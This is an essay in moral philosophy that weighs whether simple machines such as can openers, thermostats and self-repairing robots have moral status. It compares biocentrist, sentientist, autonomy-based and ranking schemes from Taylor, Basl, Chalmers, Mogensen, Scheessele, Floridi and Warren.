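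This argument does little to support moral status for machines, even those with a good of their own. Machines share no ancestors with us, and no meadow depends on a mower in the way that it depends on bees. The belief about superiority doesn't show that machines have worth either. Taylor argues that people rank themselves above other species only by using human standards, and a machine's defender could say the same about drills, which bore better than any person can. But that would show only that we have no neutral ranking of people and drills.

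The philosopher John O'Neill also denies that having a good entails moral status. He argues that a person can, without contradiction, know what makes a thing flourish and be indifferent to its flourishing, or even think that it ought not to flourish. For example, a virologist may know which conditions suit the smallpox virus and be glad that it now survives only in laboratories.

A biocentrist can answer that the virus's good counts but human lives count far more. Smallpox doesn't refute that answer, since a very small consideration would be hard to notice beside so many deaths. The landmine spoiled by damp is a better case, because even someone who thinks damp is bad for the mine will find it hard to feel any regret on its behalf. Neither example is needed for O'Neill's logical point, which is that if a thing's good gives us a reason to act, something has to explain why.

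His own explanation is that caring for many living things for their own sake is part of a good human life. By that standard, a machine's moral status would depend on whether a good human life also includes caring about machines for their own sake. Some people do care about steam engines in that way, but we don't usually think a life without such care is missing anything.

### Is it the right kind of good?

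A machine's good may not be the kind that matters for moral status. Basl reports that Rosati (2009) and Behrends (2011) argue that teleo interests are only relative goods. If so, oil merely serves one of an engine's ends. Beneficence is concerned with welfare, so a good of this kind would not even make the engine a candidate for moral considerability. Sapontzis, whom Dussault quotes, made a similar point about tractors. A tractor needs oil to run efficiently, but getting it serves the farmer's interest.

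The philosopher Wayne Sumner gave a fuller reason for thinking that serving an end is not the same as promoting welfare. As Dussault explains his view, welfare is how well a life is going *for the individual whose life it is*. Sumner contrasts this with perfectionist value, which something has by being a fine specimen of its kind. For example, a woman at the end of her life might be proud of how far she had developed her talents and still wish she had spent more time just hanging around. That would have made her a less accomplished human being, but she would have been happier and her life would have gone better for her.

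Sumner thinks it is easy to explain what "good for her" means if welfare depends on a person's own attitudes, because those attitudes supply the point of view from which things go well or badly. A theory that leaves attitudes out needs another explanation. Sumner doesn't rule one out in advance, but he finds none in Attfield or Taylor and concludes that they have described the excellence of plants, not their welfare. On his view, a sharp blade likewise makes a mower a better mower but doesn't benefit it.

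This objection applies even if the machine's ends are its own. Dussault points out that a standard can be intrinsic to a thing without concerning how things go *for* it, just as a rock's tendency to fall belongs to the rock but isn't relative to the rock's point of view. If we proved that the robot on the empty planet has original ends, we would know that its worn bearings fail to meet the robot's own standard, but we would still need a reason to think that the robot is worse off as a result.

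An animal can fare better when part of it doesn't work properly. A honeybee whose sting doesn't work is defective, but she may well be better off that way, since stinging usually kills her. Dussault uses this case against Varner, who held that fulfilling biological functions is part of an animal's welfare. If proper functioning is not itself welfare for a bee, it would be odd if it were welfare for a buttercup, which has functions but no feelings.

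His reply on behalf of the biocentrists is the best available. He concedes that only sentient beings have a welfare but argues that what Sumner calls perfection is really health. "Good for" can mean either "promotes welfare" or "promotes health", and plants have health even if they have no welfare. Christopher Boorse observed that biologists freely describe plants as diseased. Calling a plant's good "perfection" makes it sound like an achievement, which seems irrelevant to what we owe anybody. Looking after something's health sounds much more like doing it good.

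Dussault admits he hasn't shown that health is enough for moral considerability, since an opponent can insist that only benefits to welfare count. He leaves the question open and suggests that the answer depends on what makes it rational to care about or respect something.

The reply also supports the case for machines less than the case for plants. Dussault equates health with the normal functioning of a thing's parts, and on Basl's theory a mower's parts have functions too, so a mower in working order would be healthy. Anyone who finds that absurd, as Attfield surely would, has to add a condition to the definition, most obviously that healthy things maintain and repair themselves. That would cover the oak and perhaps the robot with the bearings, but not the mower.

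### Preferences

Kaufman thinks a thing needs the capacity for preferences to have moral status. According to Attfield, Kaufman reaches this conclusion partly by elimination, because he thinks broader accounts of interests count far too many things as having interests, including machines.

Kaufman also argues that sentience is not enough. He imagines a creature that can feel pain but has no preferences, so it does not prefer that the pain stop. Attfield is inclined to say that pain is unpleasant by definition, but he bases his answer on suffering. He argues that any sentient creature can suffer and that suffering is necessarily undesirable, so the creature has an interest in avoiding it.

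People with a condition called pain asymbolia come close to Kaufman's description. They report that a pinprick hurts, but they don't mind it and may even smile. If Kaufman's creature is this indifferent to everything, its pain doesn't seem to harm it, and Kaufman is right that pain alone gives it no interests. If it suffers, Attfield is right that it has an interest in relief, but then it is hard to believe that it doesn't want relief. Attfield's answer applies to suffering but doesn't quite address the case Kaufman described.

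Kaufman wanted to exclude machines, but he may not have succeeded. Attfield notes that Kaufman was willing to accept appropriate behaviour as a sufficient sign of preferences. Walter's tortoise, a machine with a handful of components, sought out very bright light only when its battery was low. In an animal, we would call that a preference that varied with hunger. Unless "appropriate" means something more demanding, the tortoise's behaviour is enough to show that it has preferences by Kaufman's standard.

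Shelly Kagan thinks that agency is enough for moral standing, even without consciousness, according to *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (Ladak, 2023). Agency here involves having preferences and goals and acting on plans to achieve them, and Kagan thinks a minimal form of it is enough. He imagines a civilization of alien robots with complex aims but no experiences. An Earth scientist captures one to dissect it, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be horrendous to go ahead.

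Ladak objects that the story is so emotive that we can't tell whether the robots' agency is what moves us. We also learn little about simple machines from it, since a thermostat has no plans or mother. Ladak would grant standing to a non-conscious machine only if its preferences and goals were complex enough. This excludes the tortoise, but a defender of the threshold has to explain why many connected goals would count if one simple goal doesn't. Perhaps things can matter to a system only when its goals are connected, though Ladak is unsure whether anything matters to a system that merely has goals.

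### Sentience

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that a thing that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests. His example is a stone that a schoolboy kicks along the road. Nothing the boy does affects the stone's welfare, because it can't suffer, whereas a mouse would have an interest in not being kicked. Delon, in *Agential value*, lays out the reasoning behind such views. Moral status protects interests, only something with a welfare has interests of the relevant kind, and having a welfare presupposes a point of view.

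DeGrazia applies this reasoning to machines. Something has moral status only if we have obligations concerning it *for its own sake*, and he thinks a thing has a "sake" only if it has a standpoint from which events can go well or badly. He considers a car that needs oil to run, a painting that needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon, which needs not to be obliterated to go on existing. Each needs something to be a certain way, but none of them experiences anything that happens to it.

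DeGrazia counts any form of caring as sentience. He imagines a robot that takes a child to school and is annoyed with itself for being late twice in a week. If the robot really were annoyed, it would be sentient and have moral status, even though it wouldn't be alive or able to feel bodily pain. A thermostat in a draughty house may run the heating all night without reaching 20 degrees, but it isn't frustrated by the failure.

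This argument doesn't show that having a good of one's own is insufficient for moral status. DeGrazia agrees with Goodpaster that having interests is sufficient, but denies that machines have any. The two disagree about which things have interests. DeGrazia's examples will therefore seem irrelevant to a biocentrist, who thinks that acid is bad for a maple in a way that being obliterated is not bad for the moon.

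Goodpaster argued against requiring sentience for moral status. According to Ladak, his argument was that sentience is an adaptation that helps organisms avoid threats to their lives, so life is more fundamental. But a capacity can be valuable for reasons other than what it evolved to do. Affection between couples may have evolved because it helped them raise children, yet nobody concludes that a childless couple's affection matters less than their fertility. Also, if protection is what matters, then a switch that protects a kettle by turning it off when it boils dry is no worse for lacking feeling.

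### Consciousness without feeling

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that moral status requires consciousness but not pleasant or unpleasant feelings. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. He imagines philosophical Vulcans, named after the *Star Trek* aliens, who consciously see, think and pursue projects such as advancing science but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

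Chalmers supports this judgment with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between faint feelings and none could remove a Vulcan's moral status. If they matter less, then existing people with a narrow emotional range matter less than passionate people, and Chalmers finds that view monstrous too. A critic could reply that small differences sometimes cross an important threshold, but the argument is still a serious challenge to Singer and DeGrazia.

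To test whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, Chalmers imagines zombies, which are as much like humans as possible but have no experiences. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless somebody diverts it toward five zombies. He is fairly confident that we should save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, and in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

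Whether or not zombies have moral status, their case doesn't support the claim that a can opener has it. If zombies do have moral status, the likely reasons are the ones Chalmers mentions, such as intelligence, rationality and agency, and a can opener has none of these. If they don't, the case for the can opener is even weaker, and so is the case for biocentrism. A zombie that is a physical copy of a person has a heart that pumps blood and wounds that heal, so anyone who thinks it has no moral status must also think that a living body's good doesn't matter morally without consciousness.

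Chalmers suspects that welfare depends on consciousness, because things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only *to* a conscious being. But he allows that forests and zombies might have a "partial welfare" that means nothing to them. He doesn't discuss mowers here, but someone who gave forests moral status on this basis would have to answer the parity argument before excluding machines.

### Autonomy

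Vulcans have goals and judgments as well as consciousness, so it is unclear which of these gives them moral status. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, tries to separate them by imagining a filter feeder fixed to the sea floor, whose only experience is one constant, muffled tone. He doubts that it matters more than an otherwise similar organism that hears nothing, and thinks any difference must be small. He concludes that consciousness can't be the only thing that makes it wrong to kill a Vulcan, and he proposes autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reflection.

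Mogensen's example of an autonomous agent is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, understands her circumstances, and acts on her judgments. Nobody has implanted her values in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind. She feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Mogensen argues that she therefore has no welfare, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them emotionally, at least to some degree. Some philosophers hold that a thing fares well by developing its nature, whatever it feels, but Mogensen notes that leading versions of this view apply only to living things, and Artemis need not be alive.

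Mogensen thinks we could still wrong her. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if the protein would do her good and she would never notice. It is wrong because it overrides the housemate's decision about how to live, and it would still be wrong if she avoided meat for moral reasons unrelated to her own welfare. Since we owe people this respect independently of their welfare, he sees no reason why we should owe it only to beings that have a welfare.

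The argument is persuasive about the housemate, but it less clearly applies to Artemis, because everyone whose choices we have had to respect so far could also be happy or miserable. Still, if Mogensen is right, moral status does not require a good of one's own, and Goodpaster's list of possible beneficiaries leaves out some moral patients.

Mogensen does not claim that autonomy can exist without consciousness. He finds it plausible that a being with no experiences could not have rational beliefs about its surroundings. People with blindsight can guess correctly whether an object is present in a part of the visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem justified in believing their guesses until they learn how reliable those guesses are. A zombie, which has no experiences at all, would be in the same position with everything around it.

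Mogensen offers his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so a machine that fails one of them might still be autonomous. But a thermostat doesn't judge that warmth is worth having when it turns on the heating, and it can't reconsider. Conditions weak enough to include a thermostat would leave out whatever made autonomy seem to deserve respect.

### Basl's case against teleological welfare

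Basl can't deny that corkscrews have a welfare by saying that welfare needs a mind. Dunnington explains that Basl's 2019 book sorts theories of welfare by whether they appeal only to conscious states, to a relation between conscious states and the world, or to facts that may involve no conscious states. Basl argues that the first two kinds face many problems and that there are good reasons to prefer the third, which leaves room for the welfare of plants and artifacts. He attacks the assumption that anything with a welfare has moral status, whereas critics of biocentrism have usually denied that plants have a welfare.

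Basl's argument relies on the corkscrew, and few people would dispute that corkscrews have no moral status. But someone who is just as sure that welfare always matters can conclude instead that corkscrews have no welfare. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know why a corkscrew's welfare wouldn't matter. According to the publisher's description of the book, Basl holds that the well-being of non-sentient things is morally significant only to the extent that it matters to sentient beings.

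Mogensen worries that views like this amount to a prejudice against the unconscious. On these views, the same bad event matters in itself if it happens to a conscious being and doesn't matter at all if it happens to an unconscious one. That looks arbitrary if both beings are equally capable of faring badly.

The charge seems unfair, because teleo interests don't appear to matter for their own sake even in conscious beings. Dussault imagines a person who never wants children and learns of a disease whose only effect is sterility. He uses the case to show that health and welfare can diverge, since the disease damages the patient's health but makes life simpler. Hardly anyone would think the disease was a misfortune for this patient, which also shows how little the body's ends count when they are unconnected to anything the person cares about.

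A biocentrist might say that the patient's wishes outweigh the damage. But suppose the patient is a man of eighty who doesn't care whether he is fertile, and his doctor could restore his fertility by pressing a button, with no cost, risk or other effect. If the ends of his reproductive system mattered for their own sake, the doctor would wrong him slightly by not pressing the button, which is very hard to believe. One could still hold that such ends matter only in things without minds, but it would be strange if they stopped mattering as soon as their owner could think.

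This argument seems a better defence of Basl's conclusion than the corkscrew example, because it doesn't start from a judgment about machines. It also counts against the moral status of trees, as Basl intends. A biocentrist can resist it only by finding something in a tree's good that the old man's reproductive system lacks. The most plausible candidate is the survival of the whole organism, and requiring that would deny moral status to any machine that does nothing to keep itself going.

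### Might a thermostat be conscious?

Simple machines could also have moral status if they turned out to have experiences. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers took seriously the idea that wherever there is information, there is experience. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling has one state that turns on the heating, one that turns on the cooling, and one that does nothing. Chalmers suggested that a different, very simple experience might correspond to each state, without anything like thought or a sense of self. He presented this as speculation, and few philosophers accept it. By the same reasoning, a mousetrap might have one experience when set and another when sprung.

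Even if the speculation were true, the thermostat might not have moral status. Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He judges that it has no moral status because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to grant the blob partial moral status but is unsure. Ladak reports that Kagan and Basl deny moral standing to a being whose only mental states are experiences of colour. Kagan thinks we would be much more likely to grant it standing if it also preferred seeing blue.

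If the thermostat did have moral status, that status would come from its experiences, not from the good people have in mind when they say that dust is bad for its contacts. Working properly might not give it the best experiences. Suppose the state that turns on the heating felt pleasant and the other two felt like nothing. A thermostat stuck in that state would be broken and the house would be unbearably hot, but its experience would be as pleasant as it could be, and a repairman who cleaned its contacts would be harming it.

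## Where schemes that rank moral status place simple machines

A thermostat that feels nothing could still have moral status if having a good of its own is enough, but it might matter as much as an oak or far too little to notice. Several philosophers have proposed schemes for sorting things by how much they matter or by what makes them matter, and these schemes place simple machines very differently.

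### The moral status pyramid

Scheessele calls his scheme a map of moral status. He draws it as a pyramid, which three thresholds divide into four regions. From the top down, they are:

1. *Full* moral status, for things that meet the threshold of moral agency, such as normal adult humans.
2. *Significant-full* status, for things that are sentient.
3. *Minimal-significant* status, for things that have a good of their own.
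4. *Negligible-minimal* status, for things that meet none of the thresholds.

Each thing belongs in the region of the highest threshold it meets. Scheessele also assumes that whatever meets one threshold meets all the lower ones, so that every moral agent is sentient and every sentient thing has a good of its own.

He sets the upper thresholds low to give machines the best chance of meeting them. Sentience requires only enough consciousness to feel pleasure and pain. A moral agent, based on Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert's definition of morality, is roughly a rational person who can endorse a public system of norms. He doesn't require free will or Kantian rationality. Even so, he concluded in 2018 that no foreseeable machine would count as a moral agent, partly because nobody agrees on what a person is.

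Scheessele considered a sliding scale but chose thresholds. Thresholds create gaps, because something that barely has the required capacity qualifies while something that makes better use of a similar capacity may not. A sliding scale avoids these gaps but could imply that it is worse to harm a clever person than a less clever one. Thresholds are awkward for borderline machines such as Walter's tortoise, which could find power but couldn't mend itself, because the pyramid has no place for a thing that partly has a good of its own.

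### Placing a can opener, a thermostat, an oak and a dog

None of the four can endorse a system of norms, so none has full moral status, which is the top of the pyramid. The dog can feel pain, which puts it in the region below. Human babies can't endorse norms either, so the pyramid seems to put them in the same region as dogs.

Scheessele thinks the oak has a good of its own, though as far as anyone knows it isn't sentient. The one in his yard drops large branches in a drought and drops acorns on his house in late summer, regardless of anyone else's good. The oak therefore has minimal-significant status.

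Where the can opener and the thermostat go depends on which theory of ends we accept:

- If ends come from feedback, the thermostat joins the oak and the can opener stays at the bottom.
- If ends come from selection, and designers' choices count as selection, both machines join the oak.
- If ends come from self-maintenance, both stay at the bottom, since neither keeps itself in being.

Moosavi would leave both at the bottom even if they have ends, since she thinks those ends benefit only us.

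Scheessele relied on selection when he argued that the NAO robot has a good of its own, so he ought to rank both machines with the oak. He comes close near the end of his paper, where he remarks that even some non-intelligent machines may have a good of their own and so belong in the same region as plants. He gives no examples, and "some" seems too cautious. Somebody chose the bend in a paper clip because it grips paper. If selection is enough, almost every artifact ranks with the oak, and the bottom region is left with things like gravel and driftwood.

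The remark also goes beyond Scheessele's starting assumptions. He assumes only that it is possible for an *intelligent* machine to have more than instrumental value. He supports this by pointing out that people now design machines to act with some independence, which is not true of can openers. In an earlier version of the paper, he assumed outright that intelligent machines can have more than instrumental value.

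For non-intelligent machines, he cites Kaufman's argument that machines have interests if plants do. But Kaufman also thought that interests require preferences. If Kaufman is right, the minimal-significant region is empty and the oak ranks at the bottom with the can opener. His argument therefore supports ranking plants and machines together, but not ranking them above gravel.

### Functional morality and the lifeboat

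Scheessele's remark has little practical effect, because he thinks a machine places obligations on us only if it is intelligent and has *functional morality*. The term comes from *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to morally relevant features of a situation, even though it is not a full moral agent. Wallach and Allen distinguish this from operational morality, in which designers build their own values into a machine that assesses nothing. A gun with a childproof safety catch and a kettle that turns itself off have only operational morality.

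Scheessele argues by analogy that, since real moral agency gives a thing the highest moral status, functional morality might mark the point within the oak's region at which we should start taking obligations to machines seriously. A machine with functional morality would also take an active part in our moral world.

The analogy is weak, because functional morality concerns how a machine treats others. A hospital robot that waits for a patient's consent before lifting him is good for the patient, but it is hard to see why this would make smashing the robot any worse *for the robot*. We don't require babies to respond to moral considerations before we owe them anything. Scheessele doesn't require it of oaks either, since he takes it for granted that people can have obligations toward plants. So a can opener and an oak might share a region of the pyramid even though we could owe anything only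 to the oak, and the pyramid doesn't explain that difference.

Scheessele also argues that we should never owe a machine more than we owe a plant. In support, he imagines a lifeboat with room for one more occupant, either an intelligent machine or a normal adult human. Many of us would want the machine to go overboard, and would say the same if the other candidate were a family pet. The pyramid gives the same result because it places humans and pets in higher regions than machines.

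This does little to support the pyramid, since someone who thinks machines are mere tools would make the same choice. A harder case would be a lifeboat with room for either a can opener or an oak seedling. If both are in the same region, the pyramid gives us no basis for choosing between them, though most people would surely save the seedling unless they needed the can opener to get at their only food.

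### Can something have moral status if we owe it nothing?

Scheessele takes his definition of moral status from *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It holds that anything with moral status can be wronged. We ordinarily wrong someone by failing to do something we owe them. If we owe a can opener nothing, we can't wrong it, so by this definition it has no moral status.

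Clarke and Savulescu (2021) write in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that if something has moral status, harming it is morally bad in at least one respect, and anyone who wants to justify the act overall has to take that harm into account. Having to take the harm into account already looks like a small obligation.

Scheessele's abstract makes functional morality the threshold for *any* obligation to a machine, which contradicts his definition if some machines without functional morality have moral status. His conclusion avoids this contradiction because it says only that we may have no *meaningful* obligations to such machines, so we might still owe a can opener something too slight to matter in practice. This fits a point he takes from Basl and Sandler, that a thing can have moral status while deserving little or no concern.

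However, even a very slight obligation should make a difference when nothing else is at stake. Suppose a cook is putting away a can opener that nobody will ever use again. She can hang it on either of two equally convenient hooks, one of which is under a dripping pipe. If the can opener has any moral status and rust is bad for it, she has a reason to choose the dry hook for its sake. Anyone who thinks she has no such reason should deny either that rust is bad for the can opener itself or that its good matters morally. This is a better test than the lifeboat because no person or pet is competing with the machine.

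### An agent who feels nothing

Mogensen's Artemis, who acts on her own judgments but feels nothing, is a problem for the assumption that anything that meets one threshold also meets all the lower ones. If her judgments include moral ones, so that she endorses a system of norms and keeps to it, she would seem to be a moral agent. But she isn't sentient, and if Mogensen is right that she has no welfare, she doesn't have a good of her own either.

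Ranking Artemis by the highest threshold she meets puts her at the top of the pyramid, above every dog. But if we start at the bottom and stop at the first threshold she fails to meet, she ranks at the bottom, with the gravel. The two procedures are certain to give the same result only if the assumption is true.

Scheessele partly defends his ordering. He supposes that a being conscious enough to have desires and preferences would also feel pleasure and pain. Chalmers's Vulcans, who have projects but no feelings, would be a counterexample if they are possible. Scheessele could fairly reply that we know of no such beings, and that the animals we know about fit his ordering well enough. But he designed the pyramid to place machines, and machines are the things most likely to have some of these capacities without the others.

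Artemis's example doesn't directly strengthen the case for the can opener, which isn't an agent, but it does show that the pyramid's ranking needs more support. It is easy to believe that a dog matters more than an oak, because the dog has feelings as well as a good of its own. Artemis, however, has agency but lacks the oak's good of its own. Ranking her above the oak would require an argument that agency matters more than having a good of one's own, and the pyramid's ranking rests on this assumption without an argument for it.

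### Information ethics

Scheessele suggests that the bottom of the pyramid might hold things that have only the minimal worth that *information ethics* gives to everything that exists. The philosopher Luciano Floridi presents this theory as a foundation for computer ethics in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. He argues that everything is an *information object*, a bundle of data and rules for how the thing behaves. A chess pawn, for example, consists of its colour, its position and the rules for how it moves and captures. Its material doesn't matter, since players who lose the wooden piece can use a cork instead. We can describe anything in this way if we leave out enough detail, so a woman and a can opener are both information objects.

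Floridi's argument begins with Kant's view that only rational beings have moral worth. He imagines a woman called Mary who was born brain-dead and will never be able to act freely. Most people think it would still be wrong to dispose of her organs however we liked, so she must deserve respect for something other than rationality, such as being alive. But a corpse deserves some respect too. In the *Iliad*, Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's body. Floridi concludes that life is also too narrow a requirement, and that there is no good reason to stop short of including everything that exists.

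Floridi then reinterprets Taylor's requirement that a thing have a good of its own to mean only that the thing can be enhanced or damaged. No theory of ends is needed to show that a can opener meets this requirement, but a database and a piece of gravel meet it too.

Damage, however, implies a standard. If someone melts down a can opener and makes a spoon from the steel, the can opener is gone, but the steel is no worse than before. Floridi's standard seems to be integrity, meaning that a thing stays whole and persists as what it is. A thing's good is then a matter of lasting, and the earlier example of the rusted engine in the field showed that this is a poor account of a machine's good.

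Floridi adds that this worth is minimal, that other moral considerations can override it, and that some things have much more worth than others. He doesn't think destroying an old copy of a database is a moral crime. But if two worlds differed only in that one had lost a unique database, he thinks the world that still had it would be very slightly better.

An ordinary can opener is more like the old copy, since factories mass-produce them. But if a thing matters for its own sake, the existence of others like it shouldn't make its loss trivial. A woman's death is no less bad for her because she has an identical twin. Uniqueness would be important if the variety in the world were what mattered. Floridi's example may show that a world is better for containing the database, but it doesn't show that deleting the database wrongs it.

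In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) accepts that some inanimate things deserve respect but denies that this shows they have intrinsic value. We respect other people's belongings, for example, because they are useful or dear to their owners. Brey also asks why everything with intrinsic value should have it for the same reason, since organisms, rocks and works of art might each have it for a different one. He also objects that information ethics makes a human being and a vat of toxic waste equally valuable as information objects.

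The last objection is a little unfair, because Floridi says plainly that human dignity is worth far more than a customer's profile in a database. But Brey anticipates that reply and answers that the extra worth has to come from outside information ethics. His point about belongings is the most damaging to the case for the can opener, because nearly all the respect anyone shows a can opener is really respect for its owner.

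Floridi also holds, with J. W. Sanders, that a piece of software can be a moral agent. If so, moral agents without feelings already exist, and Scheessele's ordering fails even without Artemis. Scheessele avoids this result by requiring a moral agent to be a person.

### A survey of nonhuman value

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, Gunkel (2013) thinks that Floridi's approach fails too, and blames the practice of setting criteria for moral standing. He argues that nobody has settled what moral agency or consciousness is, or how to tell whether anyone else has it. He is drawn to the idea that we confer moral standing on others through our relationships with them. His doubts may be reasonable for sophisticated robots, but a vague concept can still have clear cases. A man with a full head of hair isn't bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Likewise,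 a can opener is clearly not a moral agent.

*Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories of what has intrinsic value, includes the idea that people confer value on things. It sorts the theories by whether they concern natural or artificial things and by whether they are *subject-based* or *object-based*, but it does not rank the things themselves. A subject-based theory starts from the views of those who can hold moral views. On an object-based theory, certain things are valuable whatever anybody thinks of them.

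A can opener could appear in several parts of the grid. It can't be a subject, because Owe and colleagues think an artifact would need some intelligence to hold moral views. But a person might value it for its own sake. Their example is a handkerchief, which gains "a certain moral status" within a subject-based theory if one of the people whose views count values it intrinsically. Some object-based theories count functioning well as part of wellbeing. Owe and colleagues point out that these theories might extend to many kinds of artifacts, since people develop even the simplest tools to perform a function. An attractive can opener might also have aesthetic value.

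The grid's last category is for theories, including Floridi's, on which more or less everything is valuable. Owe and colleagues call this view *omnism*. They warn that if everything were *equally* valuable, we would have no basis for preferring one action to another, though the omnists they discuss don't claim that everything has equal value.

On a subject-based theory, a machine's value depends on facts about people. The survey cites a 2019 study by Sommer and colleagues in which children seemed to value robots more than other inanimate objects but less than living things. If those children's views counted, a robot would matter more than a can opener even if neither had a good of its own. The handkerchief would also lose its status as soon as people stopped caring about it, whereas a good of its own can't depend on people's affections in that way.

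### Warren's seven principles

In her book on moral status, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren (1997) argues that no single property can serve as the only criterion. She proposes seven principles, which the teaching blog Ethics of Global Responsibility (2008) sets out. In shortened form, they are:

1. *Respect for life*: we may not harm living organisms without good reason.
2. *Anti-cruelty*: we may not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important.
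3. *Agent's rights*: moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
4. *Human rights*: humans who are sentient but not moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
5. *Ecological*: things that are important to an ecosystem have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
6. *Interspecific*: so do non-human members of communities that include humans.
7. *Transitivity of respect*: moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

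The first three principles are based on a thing's own properties, and the rest on its relations with other things. Warren's list has two advantages over the pyramid. The fourth principle gives babies more protection than dogs, and the third would give Artemis full rights whether or not she feels anything. Warren doesn't need to assume that every agent is sentient, because a thing can satisfy one principle without satisfying the others.

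A can opener satisfies none of the first six principles. A family might come to treat a household robot as a member of its community, as some families treat a parrot, but it is hard to imagine this happening with a can opener. Only the remaining principle, transitivity of respect, could apply. Ethics of Global Responsibility uses it to explain why it was wrong for the Taliban to destroy the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in 2001. Similarly, if a man believes that his late grandmother's can opener matters for its own sake, his housemates have a reason not to throw it out. But the reason comes from him, as it does with Brey's belongings. If he changed his mind and nobody else shared his old view, the can opener would have no status.

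The oak falls under the first principle and probably the fifth. Warren can therefore rank it above the can opener just because it is alive, without a theory of ends. A defender of the parity argument will object that this assumes what biocentrists needed to prove. Warren could answer that she aims to account for our considered moral judgments, and that we do judge oaks and can openers differently. That answer is reasonable for ordinary machines but less convincing for the robot that casts its own bearings. However closely the robot's organization resembles the oak's, the first principle gives it no moral status unless it counts as alive.

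### The same things under each scheme

The table compares the schemes. Owe and colleagues don't rank anything themselves, so the column for their survey shows which kinds of theory might find value in each thing.

| Thing | Scheessele's pyramid | Floridi's information ethics | Survey by Owe and colleagues | Warren's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opener | With the oak if designers' choices create a good of its own; otherwise at the bottom | Minimal worth | Wellbeing as functioning; beauty; value that people give it | None, unless somebody attributes status to it |
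| Thermostat | With the oak if feedback or designers' choices create a good of its own; otherwise at the bottom | Minimal worth | The same as the can opener | None, unless somebody attributes status to it |
| Robot that repairs itself | With the oak on any of the three theories of ends | At least minimal worth | The same, and perhaps artificial life | None, unless it counts as alive or somebody attributes status to it |
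| Oak | Minimal-significant | More than minimal, because it is alive | Natural life; wellbeing as functioning; part of an ecosystem | Respect for life, and probably the ecological principle |
| Dog | Significant-full | More again, because it can feel | Natural wellbeing; perhaps a subject with views of its own | Respect for life and anti-cruelty, and the interspecific principle if it lives with people |

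Only the pyramid can rank the thermostat differently from the can opener, and only if ends come from feedback. The schemes disagree most about the self-repairing robot. The pyramid ranks it with the oak because of how it works. If the robot isn't alive, Warren's principles give it no moral status while it is alone on its planet. It could gain some if an explorer landed and grew fond enough of it to think it mattered for its own sake, even though the robot hadn't changed.

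## What would be owed to a machine with a good of its own

An explorer who decides that the self-repairing robot matters for its own sake still has to decide how much she owes it. She might owe it a day's work, or only a little oil if she happens to be passing. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl assumes for the sake of argument that machines without attitudes have a welfare, then argues that in practice nobody needs to worry about it.

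### Basl's two reasons

One reason is that people usually want a machine to do the job its makers intended. When a cook opens a can, she gets her soup and the can opener achieves its end, so there is no conflict. This reason applies less well when people discard a machine. For example, people scrap thermostats that still work because they want one they can control from a phone.

For cases like that, Basl holds that our legitimate psychological interests, the ones we have because of our attitudes, always take precedence over a machine's conflicting teleo interests. He supports this rule with the example of a person who doesn't want children and chooses sterilization. The operation frustrates the ends of the reproductive organs, but it is permissible because the person's preferences take precedence. Basl expects some resistance, because some people attach great importance to reproduction and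 because the preferences at stake might simply outnumber the bodily ends.

Basl therefore adds a case involving a million trees. Biologists could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing the trees and then destroying them, with no bad side effects. He thinks the experiment is permissible, even though it frustrates a vast number of teleo interests and its only immediate gain is knowledge. People who scrap machines nearly always have legitimate reasons too, such as learning about machines, building better ones or making life easier. He concludes that we may recycle our computers "with impunity".

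The sterilization case is of limited help because the preferences and the organs belong to the same person. Even if a person's wishes always override the ends of her own body, it doesn't follow that they override the good of something else. For example, a novelist may give up her own sleep to finish a book, but she may not keep her neighbour awake to do it.

The trees are separate from the biologists, so they make a better test. But the biologists may be allowed to fell them even if each tree's good has a small weight. If the knowledge counts as 1 and each tree's good as a ten-millionth, a million trees add up to only a tenth. To show that psychological interests *always* come first, Basl needs the same verdict for any number of trees. Many people would hesitate at a trillion, though perhaps only because they find it hard to imagine felling that many without side effects.

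### Vandals, rival machines and begging the question

The rule protects only legitimate interests, so a machine's good might still be a reason not to vandalize it. Basl replies that very few people want to destroy a million computers or trees for no good reason. Such destruction would also be wrong on many other grounds, so we don't need to know whether the machines' own good makes it worse.

That is fair as practical advice, but it doesn't explain what makes an interest legitimate. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could reach. We can instead imagine him smashing a warehouse full of thermostats. He enjoys it, and nobody else is left to lose anything. If his enjoyment is legitimate, he may continue, but if it is illegitimate because smashing is bad for the thermostats, then their good counts after all.

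Most people would probably mind this much less than the destruction of the last forests. Basl can't explain that by giving trees more moral importance than thermostats, because he argues in *The Moral Irrelevance of Biological Welfare*, a chapter of his 2019 book, that either both matter morally or neither does. He had earlier called teleo interests practically irrelevant, but by then he denied that they had any moral weight. On this later view, the last man wrongs neither the forest nor the thermostats.

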